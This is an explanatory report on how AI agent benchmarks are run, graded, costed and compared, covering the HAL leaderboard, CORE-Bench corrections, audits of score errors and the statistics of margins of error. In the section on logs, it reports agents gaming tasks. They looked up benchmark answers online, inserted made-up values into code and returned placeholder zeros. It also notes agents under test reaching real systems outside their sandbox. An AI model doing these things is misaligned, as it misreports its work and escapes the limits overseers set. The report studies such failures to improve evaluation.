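Most of this work only has to be done once, because developers can use the labelled trajectories to test any new judge. Grading all 305 trajectories with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting costs about $250, or 82 cents each. GPT-5.6 Luna grades them for about $15 and still gets the final status of 91.2% of subgoals right. By comparison, running Sol as the agent costs $9.56 per task. However, adding new tasks or checking the judge on new agents would require more human work.

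Other methods take less work and still give some information about the process. For *CUADebug* (2026), experts marked only the step that caused the failure in each of 204 failed OSWorld trajectories, which helps with debugging but doesn't measure progress. Dong and colleagues suggest using simple software to find repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, the most common problem in their audit. This wouldn't need a language model, but they haven't tested it against human labels, and it could misclassify a slow-loading page as a failed click.

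Checking subgoals takes more work in desktop tasks because much of the progress is visible only in screenshots. When an agent works through tool calls, as the kitchen shop's agent does, code can check most subgoals from the recorded calls.

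## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and what a shared harness reveals

A company that publishes a benchmark score for its agent has usually chosen the scaffold and model settings itself, and sometimes the grader too. A lead over a competitor can come from any of these choices. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), released in October 2025 by researchers led by a Princeton University team, addresses this by running many agents through one evaluation harness. When the researchers looked for earlier results on HAL's nine benchmarks, they found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of HAL's models with the same scaffold.

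### How the harness works

An agent's developer supplies a function called `run`, which takes tasks and returns answers. The benchmark supplies the tasks, any files they need and the code that grades the answers. For each task, the harness starts a separate environment, copies in the files and the agent, enforces a time limit, collects the answer and grades it. It then deletes the environment. The harness can do this on hundreds of rented virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

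The harness also records every call to the language model, with its settings and the number of tokens used, and calculates the cost from the provider's prices. Because the agent and the benchmark interact only through this interface, researchers can change the model, the scaffold or the benchmark without changing the other two.

### Comparing models, scaffolds and benchmarks

The first study ran 21,730 trials on nine models, from the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and cost about $40,000. Three of the benchmarks involve the web (Online-Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA) and three involve scientific work (CORE-Bench, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench). The others are 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the τ-bench airline tasks, and USACO, which has 307 problems from programming contests.

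On Online-Mind2Web, the researchers ran most of the models in two scaffolds. They used Claude Sonnet 4 there instead of Opus 4.1 because they expected Opus to cost about $20,000. The table shows five of the models, with the cost of running all 300 tasks in brackets.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% ($171) | 32.0% ($736) |
| o3 | 39.0% ($259) | 29.0% ($372) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% ($246) | 40.0% ($1,577) |
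| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% ($271) | 36.3% ($237) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% ($292) | 38.3% ($926) |

GPT-5 ranks first of the five models in SeeAct but fourth in Browser Use, and a study that used only one scaffold would have missed this difference. The paper says OpenAI's models do better in SeeAct and Claude models do better in Browser Use, but GPT-4.1 is an exception.

The researchers also built a general-purpose scaffold for several benchmarks. On the SWE-bench tasks, it did worse than a specialised scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons. With o4-mini at low reasoning effort, for example, it solved 6% of the tasks, while the specialised scaffold solved 54%. They conclude that general scaffolds are less accurate. However, they left GAIA out of this comparison because they hadn't run every model on it. The general scaffold did better in six of the nine cases where GAIA results exist for both scaffolds.

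A model's rank on one benchmark also only weakly predicts its rank on another. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, it was 0.07.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Many models can spend more or fewer tokens on reasoning before they act. HAL compared a lower and a higher setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. With more reasoning, accuracy fell in 17 combinations, stayed the same in 4 and rose in 15. The changes ranged from a loss of 22 percentage points to a gain of 27, and averaged a gain of about 0.4 points. More reasoning often failed to help, but these results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it reduced accuracy in the majority of runs.

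The paper doesn't identify a cause, and chance probably explains many of the changes. The researchers could afford only one run for most combinations, and a score near 50% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points. The largest drop was for Opus 4.1 on τ-bench, from 27 successful tasks to 16.

The reasoning settings also differ between companies. HAL tested Claude models without extended reasoning and with a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens. It tested o4-mini at OpenAI's "low" and "high" settings, whose token budgets are not public. On average, the higher setting raised o4-mini's score by about 4 points and lowered the Claude models' scores by about 1 point.

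The kind of task may matter too, since long reasoning may help more with contest problems than with customer service. All three models tested on τ-bench's customer service tasks did worse with more reasoning, while o4-mini rose from 30.9% to 58.0% on USACO's contest problems, a gain too large to be chance on 307 problems. The size of the USACO gain is uncertain because the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website now lists 53.1% and 64.8% for the same two agents.

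### When the most accurate agent is a poor choice

HAL plots each agent's accuracy against its cost. The five agents below all used the general scaffold on GAIA's 165 questions. The last column shows each agent's extra cost per additional correct answer, compared with the agent above it.

| Model and reasoning effort | Correct answers | Total cost | Cost per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
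| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 | $7.80 | not applicable |
| o4-mini, high | 90 | $59.39 | $1.43 |
| o4-mini, low | 96 | $73.26 | $2.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 106 | $122.49 | $4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4, high | 107 | $665.89 | $543.40 |

When accuracy is plotted against cost, the line through these points climbs steeply and then becomes almost flat. Opus 4 ranks first on accuracy alone, at 64.8% against 64.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it cost $543 more, which made it over five times as expensive, and it answered only one more of the 165 questions correctly. That difference in accuracy could easily reverse in a second run.

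These five agents form the *Pareto frontier* for GAIA, meaning no other agent in the study was both cheaper and at least as accurate as any of them. Opus 4 in a different scaffold falls far below the frontier, with 95 correct answers for $1,686. The frontier excludes such agents but still includes the expensive one at the top, so a buyer also has to look at its slope, which shows how much accuracy each extra dollar adds.

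The most expensive agent was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On SciCode, o3 with tools solved 9.2% of the problems for $111, while o4-mini without tools solved the same share for $1.74.

Cost comparisons go out of date quickly because providers change their prices. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Counting tokens instead of dollars avoids this problem but can change the result. Opus 4.1 is on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks by dollar cost and for three by token count. Neither measure includes the cost of an agent's mistakes, which could be much larger than the token bill for an agent that handles refunds.

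### The correction of CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data of a published paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. HAL uses 45 papers. In late 2025 it reported that the new Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that the benchmark's creators had built. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, had scored 51%.

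Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the company's coding scaffold, and also found several grading errors. The HAL team spent three days checking his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* results page.

| Scaffold and grading | Tasks passed | Score |
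|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The corrections affected nine tasks. In eight, the grader had been too strict or the question allowed more than one reading, and the team accepted the agent's answers after checking them. The team removed the ninth because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. Eight more successes should have brought the total to 43, but the reported total is 42, and the post doesn't explain the difference.

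The grading was strict because the benchmark accepted only answers within a 95% prediction interval calculated from three runs of each paper's code. This interval is the range in which a fourth result should fall, and its width depends on how much the three results vary. If the code gives exactly the same number every time, the width is zero, and the grader rejects a correct answer that has been rounded.

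Changing the scaffold added 36 percentage points under the original grading, and the corrections then added 18. These figures don't fully separate the two effects, because the grader may also have rejected valid answers from CORE-Agent, and the team has not published a corrected score for it. If none of CORE-Agent's answers to the eight tasks were valid, its corrected score would be 19 out of 44 (43%), and the scaffold change would account for 52 points. If all eight were valid, its score would be 27 out of 44 (61%), and the change would account for 34 points. The scaffold had the larger effect in either case, though each score comes from a single run.

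Claude Code did not help every model. These scores are from before the corrections:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. The results don't settle which explanation is right. Sonnet 4, which is not a 4.5 model, also improved, but by only six tasks.

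The grading errors remained hidden partly because early agents rarely got far enough to expose them, with the best scoring about 20% when the benchmark was new. Anthropic advises developers that if a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard for the model. HAL's first study had a similar warning sign, since ten of the 45 tasks were not solved by any agent.

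### What the logs showed

HAL's trajectories were too long for people to read them all, so the researchers used Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search trajectories for behaviour matching a written description. They ran Docent with GPT-5 on 2,184 trajectories from four benchmarks. The descriptions covered violations of instructions, failed tool calls, recovery from errors, checking of results, faults in the environment, and cheating.

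People then read samples of the trajectories that GPT-5 had flagged. They confirmed 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on τ-bench, and all 31 flags for checking results on CORE-Bench. These checks measure only precision, not how many cases GPT-5 missed. The published checks also don't cover the flags for cheating, which produced some of the best-known findings.

On AssistantBench, the researchers found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answer online, in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The abstract describes agents as searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task, but the printed examples are milder. In one, the agent was looking for a place to eat that was open late on Wednesdays near a Connecticut state park. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, says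 that the dataset appeared in an ordinary web search. The agent recognised it as a test for AI systems, noted the answer and planned to verify it. In the other two *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* examples, the agent saw the answer and carried on without using it.

Other shortcuts were more clearly improper. When DeepSeek V3 couldn't run a paper's code on CORE-Bench, it edited the file to insert made-up values. Another agent used its general knowledge of such algorithms to guess which of two used more energy. On SciCode, an agent returned a table of zeros instead of calculating the numbers.

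The most expensive problem the researchers discovered was in τ-bench, whose official code included a scaffold that gives the model a few worked examples, some of which were test tasks. They had already spent about $1,000 on trials with this scaffold and had to discard the scores. The logs were still useful for seeing how much failures can differ in seriousness. One agent charged a customer with a $1,000 budget $2,010 and used the wrong payment method, which counts the same towards the success rate as declining to book.

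Some failures had little to do with the model. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged a fault in the environment, such as a crashed browser, in 56% of failed trials and 2% of successful ones. Without these faults, the agents might still have failed later for another reason. To find out, the researchers would have had to restart each trial from the point of the fault, which they couldn't afford.

Agents that checked their results succeeded more often, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, the task and the length of the trial. They present checking as a cause of success, but the link may partly exist because agents that were already succeeding were more able to check. On CORE-Bench, an agent counted as checking its work if it produced the paper's output files before writing its report, which it couldn't do if it never got the code to run.

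Agents can find answers online only if the test environment lets them. In 2026, several AI companies reported that agents under test had reached real systems outside the test environment. An evaluator therefore has to enforce isolation in the environment and verify it before the first trial, because telling an agent it is in a simulation doesn't restrict what it can reach. Benchmarks that use live websites can't be fully closed off, so the agents need narrower permissions and someone has to monitor the trials. HAL encrypts the logs it publishes so scrapers can't collect answers from them.

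### What a shared harness cannot settle

HAL was originally designed on the assumption that one scaffold could serve many models about equally well, but the CORE-Bench results undermined that assumption. Opus 4.1 scored 9 points higher than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but 36 points lower in Claude Code. Testing models in a shared scaffold shows which model works best in that scaffold. Letting each developer choose a scaffold shows what each model can do at its best, but the comparison then also measures how much work went into the scaffold. Both approaches are valid, but readers need to know which one produced a score. The HAL team now wants AI companies to name the scaffold whenever they publish results, and is considering using different scaffolds for different models.

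The harness also can't control how providers run the models. Together AI replaced one version of DeepSeek R1 with another under the same name, so trials before and after the switch tested different models. OpenRouter could send two requests for the same model to copies that were compressed to different degrees. If a provider refuses a request because of heavy traffic and the scaffold doesn't report the error, the harness counts the failure as a wrong answer. HAL's own records later turned out to contain errors too.

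A leaderboard goes out of date unless someone keeps paying for new trials. HAL's website now covers 26,597 trials, but its newest models are from November 2025, and the team has stopped adding new ones. It now focuses on measuring reliability, which led to the study by Rabanser and colleagues. For CORE-Bench, which it considers solved, the team planned to open a second test set with different papers and then try agents on real papers at a larger scale. These should be harder, because CORE-Bench includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and tests only some of each paper's results.

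## Two audits of published scores and what makes them comparable

Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ by ten points, and readers often can't find out why. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe such a case on SWE-bench Verified. They spent an afternoon with two reports and the benchmark's code and still didn't know which score to cite. The scores came from different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. They then checked what twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose about their evaluations. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, a separate audit, Liu (2026) recalculated scores on HAL and τ²-bench from stored records and found errors that no reader could have noticed from the scores alone.

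### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for five kinds of information:

- *Benchmark identity*: the version, the exact set of tasks and the version of the grader.
- *Harness specification*: the scaffold, its tools, the rule for stopping and the software environment.
- *Inference settings*: the model, how it chose its words, the number of attempts and the date.
- *Cost*: tokens, dollars or time.
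- *Failure breakdown*: how many tasks failed for each type of reason.

Each field scored 1 if the paper disclosed the information, 0.5 if it partly disclosed it and 0 if it didn't. A paper's score is the average of its field scores. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, OSWorld and Mind2Web. The other four introduced older static tests of language models, such as MMLU and HumanEval.

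| Field | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, so readers can't tell whether a result took one attempt per task or a search through a thousand attempts.

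None of them identified the test environment exactly, either. Several named a container image by a tag such as "latest", but a maintainer can later attach the same tag to different software. A *digest* always refers to the same environment because it is a code calculated from the image's contents and changes whenever they do.

The harness field, which doesn't apply to static tests, slightly raises the agent papers' average, although the researchers suggest it lowers it. The other four fields alone would give an average of 0.36. The gap comes mainly from cost, benchmark identity and failure breakdowns.

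A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, and some of the scores are inconsistent. AgentBench, a collection of eight test environments, got full marks for inference settings because it stated its sampling method and made one attempt per task. SWE-bench stated both too, but got only half marks because it didn't name the software that ran its open model, though AgentBench didn't name its software either. MBPP, a static coding test, got full marks for reporting the cost of training, but SWE-bench also reported a training cost and got zero. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstracts and project documentation because online versions of the papers failed to load.

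The averages are therefore rough, and they describe papers that introduced benchmarks, most of them several years old. But newer reports can have the same problem. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses a week in September 2026 when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. The published figures put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first in agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie doubts this ranking because such results often come with very little information about the scaffold, prompts, tools or sampling.

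### How ungraded trials produced a 13-point gap

Full disclosure would not have prevented the errors that Liu found. HAL, the leaderboard that runs many agents through one harness, had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower, which suggested that using a general scaffold greatly reduces accuracy.

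The real cause was that the harness had graded only about half of the Generalist's trials. τ-bench runs its grader when a conversation formally ends, which happens if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist usually finished its work, sent the customer a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't answer with the stop marker, so the grader never ran and the harness recorded a failure. The kitchen shop's agent could likewise pay a refund correctly, say goodbye and be marked as failing because the grader never checked the refunds table.

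The harness graded 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions from the ungraded trials on a fresh copy of the database and applied the benchmark's own grading rule. The Generalist's overall success rate on these tasks rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the scaffolds disappeared. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all trials graded |
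|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points. Its score for each model is based on 40 to 82 trials, too few to show whether differences of that size are real.

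Most of the gain comes from tasks where the agent only has to look something up. τ-bench passes such a trial whenever the database is unchanged, which is also why an agent with empty replies could score 38%. Liu's correction therefore makes the grading equal for both scaffolds, but doesn't show that the Generalist gave customers the right information. The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a change to the database, where the success rate rose from 28% to 33% and each of the 23 newly passed trials contains the required change.

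### Costs counted twice and actions the agent never took

In a separate error, HAL counted some language-model calls twice when it calculated costs. An agent's call passes through several layers of software, and HAL's logging tool can record the same call in two of them. Both entries list the same response and number of tokens, and HAL added up all entries.

This exactly doubled the reported tokens in 70 of 134 runs, while 46 runs had the correct total. For example, HAL listed Claude Opus 4.1 in the Tool-Calling scaffold at $149.98 for the airline tasks, when the actual cost was $74.99. Doubling every cost would have kept the agents in the same order, but the error inflated only some of the costs.

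Large differences in HAL's published costs are still informative. On SciCode, o3 with tools was listed at $111 and o4-mini without tools at $1.74 for the same share of solved problems. Liu found that HAL had counted costs correctly for all SciCode runs without tools and roughly doubled most of the others. If the o3 run was one of those doubled, it cost about $55, which is still about 32 times as much as the o4-mini run. But if one agent's published cost is less than twice another's, the first may actually be cheaper.

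HAL's records of what agents did on τ-bench were also wrong, because they included the grader's actions. The benchmark's software adds every action it executes to a list. To determine the correct final database, the grader resets the data and carries out the correct actions with the same software, which adds them to the same list. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. Of these, 58 show the complete correct solution even though the agent had not called any tool.

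This can cause errors in process-level evaluation, though it doesn't change the success rates. If the kitchen shop searched such records for a `verify_identity` call before each refund, it might find the grader's call and conclude that a careless agent had followed the policy. Cutting off the end of each record isn't enough, because the harness sometimes added the agent's closing message after the grader's actions.

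### Regrading old trials

A benchmark's maintainers can correct a grader and apply it to trials they have already stored, and τ²-bench has a command for this. Liu tested the command on public records and found that regrading can change scores in unexpected ways:

- In the banking tasks, the maintainers had announced corrections and warned that scores before and after weren't comparable. The corrections turned some failures into successes. Of the 136 possible pairs among 17 submissions, four changed order, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
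- In the airline tasks, the maintainers had changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks and listed the changes without a warning about comparability. Liu regraded 800 older trials, and 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction. Scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 percentage points, which reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- In the telecom tasks, the command misread four files. In these trials the agent had worked alone and operated the customer's phone itself. The command recognises such trials by the agent's name, and these files used a slightly different one. It therefore rebuilt the environment without the phone tools, so the recorded repairs had no effect. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%.

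The banking and airline changes were corrections, so the new scores may well be more accurate than the old ones. The problem is comparing them with scores from the old grader. The telecom scores are wrong, but the command printed warnings about individual tool calls and then reported the scores as normal results.

### The maintainers' response and the proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three in its own archive. The leaderboard now has notes explaining that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and shouldn't be compared directly with Tool-Calling's, and that users should remove the grader's actions before studying the records. By 3 November the team had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived files, and the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench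 had not replied to the reports about their software.

Liu's audit also needed a correction because the first version checked only the end of each record and so missed the grader's actions in 73 Generalist trials. The HAL team confirmed the errors about four weeks before Liu published this correction, so its confirmation may not cover the exact final figures. The audit covers only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such errors are. Liu expects many more because other benchmarks have similar software, which is plausible but untested.

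Liu proposes five checks that need no change to the tasks or grading rules:

- Publish the share of trials that the grader actually scored next to each success rate. "30%, with 51% graded" would have warned readers at once.
- Count each model response once when adding up costs, and publish the ratio between the total of all log entries and the corrected total. A ratio of exactly two is a clear sign of double counting.
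- Label each recorded action with whoever took it: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
- Name the version of the grader and the task data for every score. After regrading, publish the old and new results side by side, and stop the process if too many replayed tool calls return something different from before.
- Put a list of known errors inside the downloadable data, because people who copied the files earlier won't see a note on a website.

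### Where a range of scores comes from

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in interactive environments, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Only the 70.3% can be compared directly with other models' scores on the standard setup. Summarising the results as "70–100%" would be correct but misleading, because readers might take the range for a margin of error.

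Scaffolds can make a similar difference elsewhere. In November 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, published a guide to building agent evaluations. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), the guide cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which OpenAI models lost up to 29.9 percentage points when the auditors replaced OpenAI's Codex scaffold with Terminus-2. The loss shrank when agents had more time per task. The time limit therefore caused part of the apparent difference in ability, and a slow server could have a similar effect.

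*A²E* (2026) compared several scaffolds, each using GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that their relative performance depended strongly on the benchmark. Some used far more tokens than others without solving correspondingly more tasks.

To compare models, an evaluator has to keep the rest of the setup as similar as possible. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks in one harness, and their scores spanned 35 points. The table lists this spread alongside other sources of variation, but the figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which source generally matters most.

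| What differs | Example | Effect on the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Seven models on ExpertCrowd-SWE | 35 points from lowest to highest |
| Scaffold | Codex and Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | up to 29.9 points |
| Set of tasks | One Online-Mind2Web result, with and without 15 tasks | 90.5% or 86% |
| Counting of attempts | An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task, given three trials | 98% (pass@3) or 42% (pass^3) |
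| Grader version | Older τ²-bench airline trials, regraded | −7 to +2.5 points |
| Chance | 60% success on 50 tasks | about ±14 points |

Faults in the software around an agent can also distort cost comparisons. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify (2026)*, an industrial study of agents that connect business software, compared a new system with an existing agent. The existing agent was supposed to stop after a successful test, but a bug kept it running until its token budget ran out. Fixing the bug roughly halved its cost without changing its success rate. The new system appeared to save 72% compared with the faulty version, but the saving would be about 45% with the existing agent's cost halved. The existing agent also changed during the study because it was in live use, so the researchers recommend stating its version and testing both systems on the same days.

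### The margin of error of a success rate

Even if nothing in the setup changes, a different selection of similar tasks would give a different score. The *standard error* measures how much.

Give each task a result of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the chance of success on a randomly chosen task. The variance of one result is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so the average of the square is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). If the results of n tasks are independent, their sum has a variance of n × p(1 − p). The success rate is this sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

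SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true success rate lies within about 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate in 95% of cases. For 60% success on 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points, so the margin is about ±14 points. For 80% success on 500 tasks, it is about ±3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. An agent that passes all 50 tasks would have a margin of zero, although an agent with a true success rate of 94% still has about a 5% chance of doing so. The formula also accounts only for chance, so it can't correct for ungraded trials, contamination or tasks that don't resemble an agent's real work.

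Developers often use noisy benchmarks because other developers report scores on them. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new language model, measured the quality of 44 candidate tests and kept four that fell below its own standard, because the model would have been hard to compare with others without them. It advises readers not to read much into small score differences on those four, which include the well-known GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. These four tests aren't agent benchmarks, but the same advice applies to a set of 50 agent tasks.

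### Why repeated trials don't replace more tasks

Running each of 50 tasks five times gives 250 trials, but the margin of error is still larger than it would be with 250 different tasks. Repetition reduces the effect of luck within each task, but it doesn't help if the 50 tasks happen to be unusually easy or hard.

With m trials on each of n tasks, the variance of the average success rate is

B / n + W / (n × m)

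where B is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks, and W is the average variance from one trial to the next on the same task. More trials shrink only the second part.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, for an average of 60%. Both rates are 0.3 away from the average, so B is 0.3² = 0.09. W is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15.

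| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | ±9.6 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | ±8.4 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | ±6.1 points |

A report that treated the 250 trials on 50 tasks as independent would give a margin of ±6.1 points instead of the correct ±9.6.

Repeated trials are still necessary for measuring reliability with pass^k, and they are the right choice when the question is only about a fixed set of tasks. If the kitchen shop wants to know whether a new prompt changed its agent's performance on 50 stored requests, it doesn't matter whether those requests represent all customers. Only the second part of the formula then applies, and five trials per request reduce the margin for one version from ±10.7 to ±4.8 points.

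### Comparing two agents task by task

Two agents being compared usually attempt the same tasks, so the comparison should use the difference on each task. Suppose agent A solves 400 of 500 tasks (80%) and agent B solves 385 (77%). If the agents had worked on separate sets of tasks, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±5 points and could easily be chance.

On shared tasks, those that both agents solve or both fail don't affect the difference. If b is the number that only A solves and c the number that only B solves, the difference is (b − c) / n and its standard error is

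√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If A alone solves 25 tasks and B alone solves 10, the margin is ±2.3 points, so A's lead of 3 points is probably real. If A alone solves 65 and B alone solves 50, the lead is still 3 points but the margin is ±4.2, so A may not be better. A's success rate is the same in both cases, and so is B's, so only the results for individual tasks show which case applies.

Two agents' results on a task can also differ just because each agent's results vary from run to run. Liu cites an earlier study with Han, in which switching a coding agent to another scaffold changed the results on about as many tasks as rerunning the same agent did. An evaluator should therefore run each agent at least twice to see how often its results change. With several trials per task, the comparison uses the difference between the two agents' average results on each task.

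### Deciding whether two scores are comparable

A reader can work through five questions:

1. Did both agents attempt the same tasks, in the same version, with none left out?
2. Does the score mean the same thing in both cases, such as the average of single attempts?
3. Did the same version of the grader score both, and did it score nearly all trials?
4. Which parts of the agents and their environments differed?
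5. Is the difference larger than chance would explain?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the scores shouldn't be compared without a correction. Scores can still be compared when scaffolds, tools or time limits differ, but the comparison is then between whole agents rather than their models. If the answer to the last question is no, the scores are comparable but don't show which agent is better.

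Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks five times. Pigott selected these tasks because they were hard for current leading models, which could disadvantage a model whose failures influenced the selection.

The scores have the same meaning, but they include partial credit, so they aren't success rates. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. If the scores counted only tasks solved completely in all five runs, neither model could score above 20%.

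The grading looks sound. The grader scored 3,495 of the 3,500 runs by the seven models. Before release, Pigott checked that the reference solution got full marks and the unchanged code got zero on every task. Nearly half of the tasks also had other test patches, such as lazy or deliberately deceptive ones, which the grader had to classify correctly. All models ran in one harness, but each used its provider's own tool interface, so the comparison is between models combined with their interfaces.

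The 3.6-point difference is too small to rank the two models. For scores between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed p(1 − p), which gives a margin of error of at most about ±13 points if the models' results on the tasks are unrelated. A task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise, but Pigott also reports no statistically significant gap. Chance would not easily explain GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 (46.5%).

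### What benchmark authors should report

Pigott released the results for only 24 of the 100 tasks and kept the rest private to limit contamination, so readers can compare the models task by task only on those 24. An author could avoid this trade-off by publishing results for every task under anonymous labels, without the tasks themselves.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the evaluation harness write a file containing their five fields after each run. A leaderboard could require this file with every submission and show which information is missing. Ganhotra (*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026) also wants leaderboards to publish an audit trail that includes any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. An audit trail would have helped readers of SWE-bench Pro scores, because many of the benchmark's tasks are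 broken.

Governments have also begun to issue guidance. In July 2026, a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first document on best practice, NAAIMES (2026), according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is for outside evaluators and builds on guidance from NIST, adding advice on matters such as *capability elicitation*, which means finding the setup that brings out what a model can do. A score from such a setup is useful for judging risks or potential uses, but, like Astra's 100%, it isn't directly comparable with a score from a standard setup.

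The newest guidance, *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026), lists missing statistical tests among the common flaws of agent benchmarks and argues that authors should report diagnostic results, not only an average. Hugging Face's guide gives an example of why a model failed, which an average does not show. In a test on analysing laboratory spectra, the model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times, 11 times because it produced no results file and twice because its analysis was wrong.

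Steunebrink also wants authors to test the grader on submissions whose correct score they already know, and to compare any LLM judge with people in a pilot study. In the Hugging Face example, a simple script produced the expected final number in all eight tasks without doing the required analysis. Once this was noticed, the grader was changed to check the intermediate values too.

Steunebrink also recommends making tasks about as difficult as the best current models can handle, which keeps a benchmark from becoming saturated but could make scores harder to compare over time. As models improve, authors have to replace easy tasks with harder ones, so 60% on next year's version may require a much better agent than 60% today. To measure progress across versions, authors would have to keep some old tasks or run older agents on the new tasks.

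## Agents in production and why many teams stay with manual checks

No public benchmark covers a company's own policies, systems and customers, so a company that deploys an agent has to write its own tests. In the most detailed study of agents in use, most of the teams interviewed had not written any.

### How teams checked their agents in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Fourteen had an agent in full use and six were running a final pilot. The researchers also received 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and their main results cover the 86 that described a system in production or pilot use.

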